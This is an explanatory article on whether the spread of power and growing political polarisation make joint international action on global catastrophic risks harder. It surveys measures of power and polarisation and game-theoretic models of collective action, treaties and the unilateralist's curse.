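# Power diffusion and polarisation as obstacles to joint action on global catastrophic risks

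## The claim and the ideas behind it

Global catastrophic risks are possible events that would seriously damage human well-being across the world, such as a nuclear war, a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. No government can deal with most of them alone. Since about 1990, some scholars and policy analysts have argued that the necessary cooperation is getting harder because the ability to shape or block events has spread to more states and to firms, groups and individuals, and because politics has grown more divided, both between countries and within them. Others reply that a world with several centres of power may be safer than one that depends on the decisions of a single government.

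### The terms

Scholars define global catastrophic risk in different ways. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) define it as a risk that could plausibly kill a tenth or more of the world's population. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed an estimated 3 to 6 per cent of humanity, would not meet that threshold.

Power diffusion is the spread of the ability to shape or block outcomes. In *The Future of Power* (2011), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye gave an example from his time in the Carter administration, when the United States could photograph any place on earth at a resolution of one metre. This ability was a closely guarded secret and had cost billions of dollars. By 2011, anyone could get a better picture from Google Earth for free. Nye used "power diffusion" only for this movement of power from governments to everyone else, and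 called the shift among states, mostly from West to East, "power transition". In the argument about catastrophic risks, "power diffusion" has a wider sense that covers both, because a new great power and a new armed group can each upset an arrangement that others have made.

Polarity is a narrower concept that refers to the number of great powers in the international system. The Cold War was bipolar, with the United States and the Soviet Union far more powerful than other states. A unipolar system has one great power, and a multipolar system has more than two. Analysts disagree about which of these terms describes the present. Power can diffuse without changing polarity, as when a technology spreads from armies to private buyers.

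Polarisation concerns how far apart actors are. Domestic polarisation divides a country's politics into camps that are distant in policy or hostile to each other. The United States, for example, joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, returned under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the other camp, whatever the distance in policy. A voter may agree with the rival party on most questions and still be unhappy if their child married one of its supporters. International polarisation is the distance between states' aims, or their hostility to one another. A recent example is Russia's veto of a United Nations resolution that called for a ceasefire and humanitarian access in Sudan.

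### Why some risks need joint action

Safety from a worldwide catastrophe is a global public good because everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing towards it. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a minister's lecture at the University of Tasmania, explains why governments spend too little on it. A country that secures its laboratories or puts safeguards on its AI systems lowers the danger for every other country but pays the cost itself, so each government has reason to hope that another will pay.

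How much harm this does depends on how the separate efforts combine. Following Jack Hirshleifer's work in the 1980s, economists distinguish three rules. Let q₁, q₂, … qₙ stand for the efforts of n countries, and Q for the protection they all receive.

Cutting greenhouse gas emissions follows the total-effort rule, Q = q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. If the world consisted of n equal countries, each would receive only 1/n of the benefit of its own cuts. A purely self-interested country would make a cut only if it cost less than that share of the benefit. The share is a half with two countries and a twentieth with twenty, so the incentive to cut weakens as the number of countries grows. Each country's inaction removes only part of the result, however, so if one of the twenty does nothing, the other nineteen can still deliver most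 of it.

Eradicating a disease leaves less room for failure, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to all the others. The smallest effort therefore sets the level for everyone: Q = min(q₁, …, qₙ). This makes eradication a weakest-link good, the kind for which having more countries does the most harm. Suppose that each country has a 99 per cent chance of eliminating the disease on its territory, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all of them succeed is 95 per cent for five countries but only 15 per cent for 190. Real countries do better than this, because rich ones can pay for vaccination in poor ones. But money does not easily buy the consent of a hostile government, so divisions between countries matter as well as their number. Restraint is also a weakest-link good. If any one of many laboratories could release an engineered pathogen, the world's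 safety depends on the most careless of them.

The third rule reverses the effect of numbers, so more actors may help. For a best-shot good, the largest effort sets the level, Q = max(q₁, … qₙ). The usual example is the invention of a vaccine, since one success is enough. If five teams each have an independent one-in-ten chance of finding a vaccine, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent; with twenty teams it is 88 per cent. More actors will not always help, because each additional inventor gives the others another reason to save their money, and some inventions need resources that only a large country or firm can gather. Splitting one large research budget into twenty small ones also differs from adding nineteen new budgets. An invention must also reach people, and a government that treats its neighbours as enemies may keep the vaccine for itself.

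### From Nye to the Munich Security Report

The idea that power is spreading came first. In *Soft Power*, Nye (1990) argued that the many Americans who feared decline as the Cold War was ending were worried about the wrong thing. The United States would probably keep more resources than any rival, but it would find it harder to turn them into results because of what he called "a general diffusion of power" away from all the great powers.

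Nye named five trends behind the diffusion of power. First, economic interdependence had made markets hard to control. Foreign exchange dealers handled $10–15 billion a day in 1975 and $200 billion in 1986. Second, corporations and other organisations that operate across borders had grown. Third, nationalism had made weak states harder to coerce. In 1953 the United States needed only a minor covert operation to restore the Shah of Iran, but Nye wrote that it was hard to imagine how many troops the same task would have taken in 1979. Fourth, military technology had spread, from hand-held anti-aircraft missiles to nuclear weapons. Fifth, the agenda had shifted towards problems such as epidemics, global warming and terrorism, where states were less opposed to one another than trying to control the same problem. Nye also described what amounts to the weakest-link problem, that strong states often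 need help on such issues from small states too weak to manage their own health or ecological troubles.

By 2011 Nye was describing world politics as a chessboard with three levels. Military power, on the top level, was unipolar, and economic power, on the middle level, had been multipolar for decades. The bottom level held everything that crosses borders outside government control, including pandemics, climate change and terrorism. He found power there "chaotically distributed", so counting great powers made no sense. In *Understanding twenty first Century Power Shifts*, Nye (2011) argued that countries should sometimes welcome a rival's growing strength, and gave the example of China's power to control its own emissions. On this reading, the spread of power creates a need for joint action and can also bring in new partners who can contribute.

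The pessimistic version owes more to Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute. In *The Age of Nonpolarity* (2008) he argued that dozens of actors, quite a few of them not states, now held meaningful power. He acknowledged that the world looked multipolar, since six major powers produced about 75 per cent of global output and accounted for 80 per cent of defence spending, but he thought this appearance deceptive. In a Project Syndicate column, which the Taipei Times (2008) ran that April, he wrote, "More decision makers make it more difficult to make decisions." He also warned that diffusion multiplied threats by strengthening rogue states, terrorist groups and militias. In a passage that appeared in The Dish's *Nonpolarity* (2008), he argued that alliances depend on predictable threats and obligations. As these grow scarce, countries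 cooperate on one issue and resist on the next, so every problem needs a new coalition.

The American Prospect's *geo pole etics* questions whether Haass's word "nonpolarity" means more than a change from "several" centres of power to "numerous" ones. The criticism is fair when applied to states, but it is weaker against Haass's point about firms and armed groups, which do not ratify treaties and have no vote in the bodies where governments bargain.

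A larger difficulty for the argument from numbers is that, as Haass himself accepted, a multipolar system can either cooperate or slide into open conflict. It can even form a "concert", in which a few major powers set the rules and discipline those who break them. If the same number of powers can produce either outcome, the outcome must depend on something besides the number. His later writing leans that way. In *A World of Mounting Disarray* (Project Syndicate, January 2022), he called the gap between global challenges and responses large and growing, and said that collective will and skilful diplomacy were lacking.

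Tobias Bunde and Sophie Eisentraut combined the two parts of the claim in their introduction to the *Munich Security Report 2025*, which the Munich Security Conference published that February. They use "multipolarization" to mean both a shift of power towards a greater number of actors who compete for influence and a growing polarisation, between and within states, over what the international order should look like. Many countries can now block a collective decision, they argue, but few are able and willing to supply what the United States supplied for decades, such as freedom of navigation, and the United States itself seems to be tiring of the role. They note that when Houthi forces attacked ships in the Red Sea, China reportedly pressed Iran to restrain them solely so that Chinese ships could pass. They also argue that governments have more reason to use their power to block when visions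 of order clash, that leaders of divided countries have less room to take a longer view, and that some leaders find that conflict abroad strengthens them at home.

They also present the case for a multipolar order in full. Optimists hope that several powers will keep each other in check and that more of them will be able to constrain the United States, which many regard as a source of risk. They expect international institutions to become more representative, and can cite the African Union's admission to the G20 during India's presidency. They also expect more countries to share the cost of global public goods and to mediate in conflicts. Some believe that international law would be stronger because Western states could no longer apply it selectively, and that a multipolar order would tolerate a wider range of cultures and political systems. The conference's polling found such optimism more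 common in Brazil, India, China and South Africa than in the G7.

For now, Bunde and Eisentraut side with the pessimists. They point to record defence spending, to failed or absent peace efforts in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine, and to a confrontational climate summit in Azerbaijan. These examples don't show which part of "multipolarization" did the damage, the larger number of powers or the polarisation between them. Another of their examples, that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cannot agree on solutions to any of today's major conflicts, is evidence against blaming the number of powers. The Council has had five vetoes since 1945, in both productive and paralysed years, so their number cannot explain the change. And at the Summit of the Future in 2024, the whole UN membership agreed on a text that Bunde and Eisentraut consider meaningful, although Russia and a few like-minded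 states tried to stop it.

Power diffusion may also contribute to polarisation. Bunde and Eisentraut suggest that worry about relative decline increases polarisation in Western democracies. If they are right, some of the harm from power diffusion is indirect, because it makes people angrier with one another.

### Four links

The claim is a chain, and it holds only if every link does.

1. Power has spread. Economic output, military force, technology and the reach of private groups need separate measurement, because one can disperse while another stays concentrated.

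2. Division has grown. This needs showing for relations between states and for politics within them, and a rise in mutual dislike is not yet a rise in disagreement over policy.

3. Each of these makes agreement harder. Here the number of actors and the hostility between them have to come apart, since the Cold War combined few great powers with deep enmity, and a concert combines several with tolerable relations. The Biological Weapons Convention is a warning against blaming numbers too readily. It has no system of verification, and according to Rhodes and Kemp the attempt to negotiate one failed in the early 2000s, when American predominance was near its height.

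4. Less agreement means more catastrophic risk. Treaties are a poor measure of safety. Rhodes and Kemp judge that international law covers nuclear weapons and climate change, but usually inadequately, whereas the detection of dangerous asteroids works reasonably well with minimal formal governance, largely through scientists at national space agencies. Rivalry can also raise the danger without wrecking any agreement. As the Australian Treasury lecture explains, states and firms have strong incentives to build risky capabilities that bring profit or strategic advantage, and weaker ones to build defences whose benefits their rivals would share.

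## Indicators of how far power has spread and division has grown

There is no consistent record of influence, so analysts usually measure the power of states by their resources, especially economic output and military spending. The results depend heavily on how analysts convert currencies and where they set the threshold for a great power.

### Shares of output and military spending

To compare economies, statisticians convert them into one currency, either at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for differences in prices so that a haircut in Chengdu counts for as much as the same haircut in Chicago. The choice decides who comes first. IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output this year at $126.3 trillion at market rates and 222.8 trillion PPP dollars. The Romanian newspaper Bursa, in *The world's largest economies in 2026*, relays IMF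 projections of $31.8 trillion for the United States and about $20.7 trillion for China, or roughly 25 and 16 per cent of the world total. At PPP, China leads by 11.7 trillion dollars, according to StatisticsTimes (2026), which compiles IMF data. That gives China about 20 per cent of the total and the United States about 14. (These shares are approximate, because the national and world figures come from different editions of the IMF's projections.)

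Market rates are the better guide to what a government can buy abroad, such as oil or advanced chips, and PPP to what it can buy at home, such as soldiers' labour. According to its *Statistical Appendix* (2026), the IMF weights countries by PPP when it averages growth rates, but adds up government finances and trade balances at market rates.

*The World in PPP* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisory council (EAC-PM), reports that China's share of world investment rose from 6.4 per cent in 1992 to almost 30 per cent, and India's from 2.2 to 10.8 per cent. "Diffusion" is a slightly misleading word for this, because much of the investment share that other countries lost went to these two very large ones.

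Military spending is more concentrated than economic output. In 2025 the United States spent $954 billion, or 33 per cent of the world total of $2,887 billion. China accounted for an estimated 12 per cent and Russia for an estimated 6.6 per cent. Fifteen states together accounted for 80 per cent. These figures come from SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm institute that compiles the standard data, which converts budgets at market exchange rates.

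The American share of world military spending fell by 4.3 percentage points in a single year. This partly reflects diffusion, since spending rose by 14 per cent in Europe and by 8.1 per cent in Asia and Oceania. But American spending also fell, mainly because the United States approved no new military aid for Ukraine through its defence budget, and SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending. The drop is therefore poor evidence that American forces grew weaker. From 2016 to 2025, spending in real terms rose by 11 per cent in the United States, 62 per cent in China, 96 per cent in Russia, 118 per cent in Germany and 207 per cent in Poland. Germany and Poland are American allies, and NATO's members together still spent 55 per cent of the world total. So some of the recent spread of military power has taken place inside one alliance, where the newly capable actors are not necessarily hostile.

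### One, two or many great powers

Scholars who look at much the same figures disagree about how many great powers there are. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue that the United States has become less dominant over the past 20 years but is still securely in first place, a position they call "partial unipolarity". They say a multipolar system needs at least three roughly matched states, and that no candidate for third place comes close to the first two. They also reject bipolarity, because they think economic output and military budgets don't capture what now makes a state strong. They counted 13 kinds of system that allow a country to control the air, the open sea and space, from nuclear submarines to heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them and more than a third in only two. In 2021 China earned almost $12 billion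 from foreign use of its intellectual property, against $125 billion for the United States.

*The End of the American Era*, a University of Maryland reply to Brooks and Wohlforth by the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson, accepts that the United States is still the strongest country but argues that their own indicators are evidence against unipolarity. The disagreement is partly about how strong a country must be to count as a pole. China may easily qualify if a pole need only be strong enough to compete seriously with the leading country, but not if it must match that country across the globe.

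*Back to Bipolarity* (Lind, 2024) takes the second view and tries to set the threshold using historical data. Lind starts with the states that historians and political scientists class as great powers between 1820 and 1990. For each decade, she divides each state's resources by those of the leading state, at first Britain and later the United States. She treats the middle half of the results as the normal range. A typical great power had between 17 and 45 per cent of the leader's output and between 23 and 105 per cent of its military spending. Even the Soviet Union, which competed with the United States for decades, reached only about 44 per cent of American output at its peak.

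By this standard, China qualifies comfortably. In *The Multipolar Mirage*, Lind (2025) puts its output at 130 per cent of America's at PPP and its military spending at 32 per cent. Japan and Germany have the economies of great powers but not the armed forces, and India and Russia come near the economic thresholds but fall far short on military spending. Lind still calls America and China the world's only great powers.

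The method also tests the measures, since a good measure should reproduce the historical list of great powers. Output per head fails this test, because many rich countries were never great powers and some great powers were fairly poor. This weakens the common argument that China can be dismissed because its people are on average much poorer than Americans.

Its 23 per cent threshold is uncertain, though. The normal range covers only the middle half of the historical cases, so a quarter of them fall below its lower edge. Applying the threshold strictly would therefore exclude some of the states from which Lind derived it. Her list for 1950 to 1990 also includes Britain, France, Germany and China, although she notes that the theorist Kenneth Waltz counted only the two superpowers after 1945. Dropping the other four would raise the threshold. According to SIPRI's figures for 2025, Russia spent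 20 per cent as much as the United States, only three percentage points below Lind's threshold, and market exchange rates probably understate what that money buys in Russia.

A third group of analysts, described in the Munich Security Conference's 2025 report, uses a looser definition, under which the world is multipolar if more than two states have significant power. This would count Brazil, France, Germany, India, Japan and Russia as poles. Some go further and argue that any state that controls an important resource, or plays a large role in one field, should count. Others prefer the term "nonpolar" because they think today's great powers are less able to settle questions of world order among themselves than their predecessors were in 1815 or 1918.

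The table applies different thresholds to a single measure, SIPRI's figures for military spending in 2025. The 23 per cent threshold comes from Lind, and the others are arbitrary.

| Minimum share of US military spending | States that pass | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | United States | 1 |
| 23 per cent | The above and China | 2 |
| 15 per cent | The above and Russia | 3 |
| 9 per cent | The above and Germany, India and the United Kingdom | 6 |
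| 5 per cent | The above and Ukraine, Saudi Arabia, France, Japan, Israel, Italy and South Korea | 13 |

The facts about the world are the same in every row, so a claim such as "the world has become multipolar, so cooperation will fail" can't be tested until its author names a threshold and explains why a state that crosses it should make agreement harder. The claim that the American lead has narrowed is much safer, and Brooks and Wohlforth accept it. Surveys of public opinion on the question show a similar three-way split.

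### Firms, armed groups and individuals

No comparable series exists for non-state actors because their power has no common unit. A company has revenue, a militia holds territory and a skilled hacker may have neither. Adding them up would also count some power twice, since governments own some of the largest companies and arm some of the militias.

Company profits are an ambiguous indicator of how far power has spread. Brooks and Wohlforth report that, among the world's 2,000 largest corporations, American firms take the biggest share of profits in 74 per cent of sectors and Chinese firms in 11 per cent. They treat this as evidence of American power. Someone who doubts that Washington can direct these firms could treat the same figures as evidence that power has moved from governments to companies. The right interpretation depends on whether the state can make the firms comply, which profits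 don't measure.

Researchers track armed groups through attacks, deaths and territory held. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, for instance, records deaths in fighting between non-state groups. Military budgets reflect such groups only indirectly. SIPRI reports that Somalia's military spending rose by 173 per cent between 2016 and 2025 as the government fought al-Shabab, an Islamist group that has gradually extended its control over parts of the country. The total was still only $199 million, about 0.007 per cent of world military spending.

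The best available indicator of how far power has spread to individuals may be the price of a capability. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, sequencing a human genome cost roughly $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 two decades later. A falling price shows that more people could afford a technology, but not who uses it or for what. Prices can also fall while a few companies hold the most capable systems, as in artificial intelligence. The evidence for this part of the first link is therefore real but piecemeal, and nobody can say how much non-state power has grown overall.

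### Division within countries

The broadest measure of domestic polarisation comes from V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. For each country and year, usually at least five experts rate how far society is split into hostile political camps, on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means that supporters of opposing camps generally get on well, while 4 means that they are hostile and that their politics spoils relations at work, in clubs and at family gatherings. The scale is therefore closer to a measure of affective polarisation than of policy differences.

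Experts differ in how strictly they score, so V-Dem doesn't simply average their ratings. Some experts rate more than one country, and many also rate the same hypothetical cases. A statistical model uses this overlap to estimate how strict and how reliable each expert is, then produces a score with a margin of uncertainty. Jennifer McCoy, Benjamin Press and colleagues used V-Dem's polarisation series in *Reducing Pernicious Polarization* (2022) and found that polarisation had risen since 2005 in every region except Oceania.

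Expert ratings of polarisation could worsen everywhere without any change in how citizens treat each other, if the news makes experts gloomier. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Andrew Little and Anne Meng, 2024) raised a similar worry about ratings of democracy. It found little global decline in more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, over a period when expert ratings fell. Researchers at V-Dem replied that they had found little sign of such a bias. The dispute doesn't settle whether polarisation ratings are biased, but it makes surveys of citizens a valuable check.

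Researchers usually measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate parties on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). A respondent who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50, and the country's score is the average gap among people who identify with a party. Where there are several other parties, researchers average the ratings of those parties, giving more weight to the larger ones.

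Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro applied this measure to twelve rich democracies over about four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024). The United States had the largest increase, from a gap of 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The gap grew more slowly in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand, and shrank in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. Survey wording and frequency varied by country, so small differences between countries deserve little weight. Still, the mixed results suggest that politics has not grown more hostile everywhere.

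V-Dem and the surveys don't flatly contradict each other, because V-Dem covers far more countries and asks about divisions in society, while the surveys ask about feelings towards parties. But among rich democracies, where the surveys are best, partisan hostility has grown in only some. One of these is the United States, which has such a large share of resources that its internal divisions could affect joint action more than those of the six countries where hostility fell.

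### Division between countries

Votes in the UN General Assembly record almost every state's position on the same questions, year after year. The simplest way to use them is to count how often two states vote alike, but the count depends on the agenda. Suppose two states always disagree about Palestine and always agree about trade. If the Assembly votes on five resolutions of each kind, they agree half the time. If it adds ten more on Palestine the next year, their agreement falls to a quarter, although neither has changed its position.

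Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten dealt with this problem in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (2017). Their model places each state on a line. If θ is a state's position in a given year, its leaning on a resolution is

z = βθ + e,

where β measures how sharply the resolution divides states along the line and e is chance. The state votes yes if z is below one cut-off, no if it is above a second, and abstains if it falls in between. Each resolution has its own β and cut-offs. The positions become comparable over time because the Assembly votes on some texts again and again, such as the annual resolution against the American embargo on Cuba. The model gives repeated resolutions the same β and cut-offs every year. If a state changes its vote on an unchanged text, the model attributes this to a move by the state and not to the agenda.

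The resulting line runs roughly from support for the American-led order to opposition to it. In editions of the series up to the early 2020s, the United States is near the supportive end, with most of Europe between it and most developing countries. China is well over on the other side. Russia moved sharply towards the West as the Soviet Union collapsed and has since drifted back. Division between the major powers has therefore grown since the early 1990s, but that was an unusually harmonious period, and a comparison starting in the early 1980s would show no such simple rise. The United States was also far from most other members in the 2000s, when its lead in resources was much larger than now, so power diffusion can't be the main cause of its isolation on this measure.

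Placing countries on a single line oversimplifies how they align. The Munich Security Conference's report points out that many countries refuse to join either camp, and that the BRICS group includes both democracies and autocracies. Governments can also change sides on one issue, as the United States did in February 2025 when it voted with Russia against a resolution on Ukraine that most European countries supported. The data also leave out the many resolutions that the Assembly adopts without a vote, on which states agree most, so the series is a better guide to how positions shift than to how much agreement exists.

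### The power to block and the power to provide

Shares of output and military spending compare what states have, but a joint effort may depend more on what a state can refuse or disrupt. On SIPRI's figures, Iran spent about half as much on its military in 2025 as Belgium did, yet China reportedly pressed Iran over the Houthi attacks. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, is missing from SIPRI's regional totals for lack of data. For a weakest-link good, states like these can matter as much as a great power.

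The power to provide has spread less than the power to obstruct. According to the Munich Security Conference's report, the United States has at least 128 military bases in more than 50 foreign countries, and the dollar remains the main currency for trade and central bank reserves. Even the BRICS countries' own development bank works mostly in dollars. If many actors can obstruct and few can provide, an average of the two kinds of power would show only moderate diffusion, though cooperation might be hardest in such a world.

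Influence also varies by issue. The report still treats Russia as America's only equal in nuclear weapons, with China on the way to becoming another, although Russia's military budget is a fifth of America's. A treaty to limit the largest arsenals needs the agreement of those two or three governments, while a plan to detect new diseases early needs the cooperation of the country where the next outbreak begins, which no ranking by wealth or weapons can identify in advance.

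## Formal models of what more independent actors do

A formal model is a simplified game in which each actor picks the option that serves it best, given what it expects the others to do. Researchers can change the number of actors in a model while keeping the hostility between them the same, which is rarely possible with historical cases. The conclusions follow from the assumptions, so most disputes are about whether the assumptions fit the world.

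### Group size and the need for a leader

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the larger a group is, the less of a common good its members will provide. Suppose that one unit of effort against a shared danger costs a country 0.35 and produces a benefit of 1, which all countries share equally. Each unit then brings the world a net gain of 0.65. If there are only two countries, each gets back 0.5 from its own unit of effort, which is more than the cost, so both act without any agreement. With three countries, each gets back only 0.33, so none acts alone. Olson added that members of a large group are less likely to notice when one of them shirks, and that a large group costs more to organise.

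He allowed an exception when one member receives a big enough share of the benefit. That member will provide the good by itself, and the rest can enjoy it without contributing. In this example, a country that received 40 per cent of the world's benefit would make the effort however many other countries there were.

The most famous application of the exception is in *The World in Depression* (1973), by the economic historian Charles Kindleberger. He argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. A stabiliser had to keep its market open to other countries' goods, continue lending in bad times and rescue banks in a panic, and he thought that only a single country could fill this role. Political scientists extended the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open and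 orderly world depends on one dominant state, or hegemon.

If the theory is right, power diffusion is harmful even when no country becomes more hostile to any other. In the example, the effort stops once the leader's share of the benefit falls below 35 per cent. Kindleberger's own case does not fit the theory well, because the United States already had the world's largest economy in the 1930s but was unwilling to lead.

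In *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985), Duncan Snidal disputed the claim that leadership must come from a single state. A few large states can replace a hegemon if together they receive enough of the benefit. For example, suppose that action costs 35 per cent of its total benefit, and that states benefit in proportion to their output at market exchange rates. Neither the United States, with 25 per cent, nor China, with 16, would act alone. But their combined share is 41 per cent, so if they split the cost in proportion to their shares, both would gain even if nobody else helped. Snidal also argued that a hegemon's decline could help, because middle-sized states that once left the work to the leader may grow large enough that the effort would fail without them. And he doubted that hegemons are as generous as the theory implies, since a state strong enough to provide a good is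 often strong enough to make others pay for it.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) explained how such a group might hold together. In the late 1970s governments were increasingly coordinating policy through institutions even as American dominance was supposedly fading, which Keohane could not reconcile with the theory. He found an explanation after hearing Kindleberger speak about transaction costs, the trouble and expense of reaching and enforcing a bargain. International institutions lower these costs by giving governments information about one another's conduct and sparing them from negotiating every issue from scratch. They also make a reputation for keeping promises valuable. Since institutions are harder to build than to maintain, they can outlive the hegemon that founded them. Keohane's argument applies only where states have common interests, so it addresses worries about the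 number of actors better than worries about hostility between them.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

Keohane relied partly on repetition, because a state that cheats today must expect the others to retaliate tomorrow. Game theorists had proved that this threat can sustain cooperation among any number of players if they are patient enough, which would make Olson wrong about large groups. Scott Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, showed that the proof leaves out the condition that the countries that have to carry out the punishment must not prefer, as a group, to forgive.

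In the running example with ten countries, each gets 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 if all act. If one cheats, the other nine can punish it by stopping their own efforts for a round while the cheat makes amends by acting alone. Each of the nine then gets only 0.1 for that round, compared with 0.65 if they forgive and carry on, so they will forgive, and the cheat knows this. With two countries, punishing can be the better choice. If acting takes 0.6 off a country's payoff, each gets 0.4 when both act and 0.5 when only the other does, so the injured country prefers to punish. The more countries there are, the more they hurt themselves by retaliating.

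Barrett then asked how many countries would sign a treaty, generously assuming that signatories always keep their word. Each country decides whether to sign, the signatories jointly choose what is best for them as a group, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself. If k of the ten countries sign and act, each signatory receives k/10 − 0.35. Three signatories would lose by acting, so they don't act. Four gain 0.05 each. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting, and the leaver gets nothing. If a fifth country joins, it gets 0.15, whereas by staying out it benefits from the other four's action and gets 0.4. The treaty therefore has exactly four signatories. In general, the number of signatories is the smallest whole number above c/d, where c is the cost of a unit and d is each country's share of its benefit. For thirty countries that number is 11.

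The table applies the rule to worlds of different sizes. The last column compares the total gain with what the world would get if every country acted.

| Countries | Countries that act | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (without a treaty) | 100 per cent |
| 3 | 2 | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 2 | 40 per cent |
| 10 | 4 | 40 per cent |
| 30 | 11 | 37 per cent |
| 190 | 67 | 35 per cent |

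Nearly all the damage to cooperation occurs as the number of countries rises from two to five. Adding more countries after that makes hardly any difference, because treaty membership grows too. The argument that diffusion prevents cooperation is therefore much stronger for a move from two powers to five than from 30 to 190.

Barrett also found that treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least. If the cost of a unit rises from 0.35 to 0.95, all ten countries sign, because the effort would not be worthwhile if any one of them left. But the total gain is then only 0.5, compared with 2.6 for the four-member treaty. Wide membership can therefore be a sign that little was at stake. Barrett (1994) had already concluded that when many countries share a resource, treaties do little to improve on what those countries would do anyway. He does not consider the agreement to protect the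 ozone layer an exception, although almost every country joined it. Its benefits were so large relative to its cost that each industrial country would have wanted to ban the worst chemicals even if no other country did. The hard part was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

Richer versions of the model let countries adjust how much they contribute. As *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains, members contribute more when a country joins and less when one leaves. Contributing less punishes the country that left, but it also hurts the remaining members. The theory also applies to infectious diseases because they cross borders that no world authority polices.

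Countries can escape the trap by tying the treaty to something else. In a later version of Barrett's model, which the lecture slides *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021) summarise, members refuse to trade with outsiders. Suppose each of the ten countries loses 0.05 for every country it can't trade with. If the other nine have signed, an outsider gains 0.9 from their efforts but loses 0.45 in trade, leaving 0.45. It would get 0.65 by joining, so it joins. If nobody else has signed, a country that joins loses all its trade and gains almost nothing. Joining becomes the better choice once more than seven others have signed. The Montreal Protocol, the ozone agreement, contains a similar trade ban, and Barrett credits it with deterring free-riders. The threat doesn't work between blocs that already trade little, which is one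 way hostility can do damage even if the number of countries stays the same.

### A catastrophe with a known threshold

In all these examples, each unit of effort does a little good. Some catastrophes may instead arrive all at once when the world crosses a threshold. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) showed that this can make free-riding much easier to overcome if everyone knows where the threshold is.

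Suppose a disaster will make each of the ten countries lose 1 unless all ten act. If a country expects the other nine to act, it gains by joining them, because acting costs it 0.35 but avoids the loss of 1 and brings the usual 0.1. If it expects any other country not to act, it has no reason to act, since it would spend 0.35 to gain 0.1. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which everyone acts and one in which nobody does. The countries now need a treaty to assure one another that they will all choose the better outcome, rather than to force them to act against their interests. Barrett thinks treaties are very good at providing this assurance.

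The number of countries still matters, but for a different reason. As it grows, the reward for being the last necessary contributor stays the same, but each country becomes less confident that all the others will contribute. Small doubts multiply, as they do in disease eradication. A country that thinks each of the others is 99 per cent reliable can be 91 per cent sure of nine of them, and it acts, but it would stay out if it had to count on 189. Mistrust can also defeat a small group. If the ten countries think one another only 85 per cent reliable, each is just 23 per cent sure of the other nine, and the effort collapses. In practice, the disaster may be avoidable without the smaller countries. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives the example of a warming limit that the world can't stay within unless large emitters such as China and the United States cut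 their emissions. In that case, it is mainly the indispensable countries that need assurance from one another.

When countries are unsure where the line is, they free-ride again. Suppose the ten countries know only that preventing disaster takes between one and ten units of effort, with each number equally likely. Each unit now lowers the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, which is worth 0.1 to the country that supplies it. Adding the ordinary benefit of 0.1 gives 0.2, well short of the cost. By Barrett's rule, a treaty would keep only two members, leaving the chance of disaster at 80 per cent.

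A little uncertainty about the threshold does not prevent cooperation. If the countries know that it is at eight, nine or ten units, a unit is worth 0.43 to the country that supplies it, and all ten will act if they trust one another to. Barrett and Dannenberg call the point where cooperation should break down a "dividing line", and they found a sharp change in behaviour around it in laboratory tests. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be matters much less, because countries can act on the average loss they expect. Scientists can therefore do more for a treaty by better estimating where the danger begins than by producing a more frightening estimate of the damage.

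### The unilateralist's curse

Free-riding means that too few actors do something useful. Having more actors can also make it more likely that one of them does something harmful, even if all of them want the best for everyone. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen judge it unwise and hold back, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and sprays, which affects the whole world.

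The mathematics is short. Each of N actors forms its own estimate of a project's value, which is the true value plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Call p the probability that one actor wrongly approves a harmful project. It holds back with probability 1 − p, all N hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

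If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, then p is 0.159, so a single actor makes the mistake about one time in six. The chance that at least one actor makes it is about 50 per cent with four actors, 58 per cent with five and 97 per cent with twenty. No actor in this model is selfish, careless or hostile, so the added risk comes only from the number of actors.

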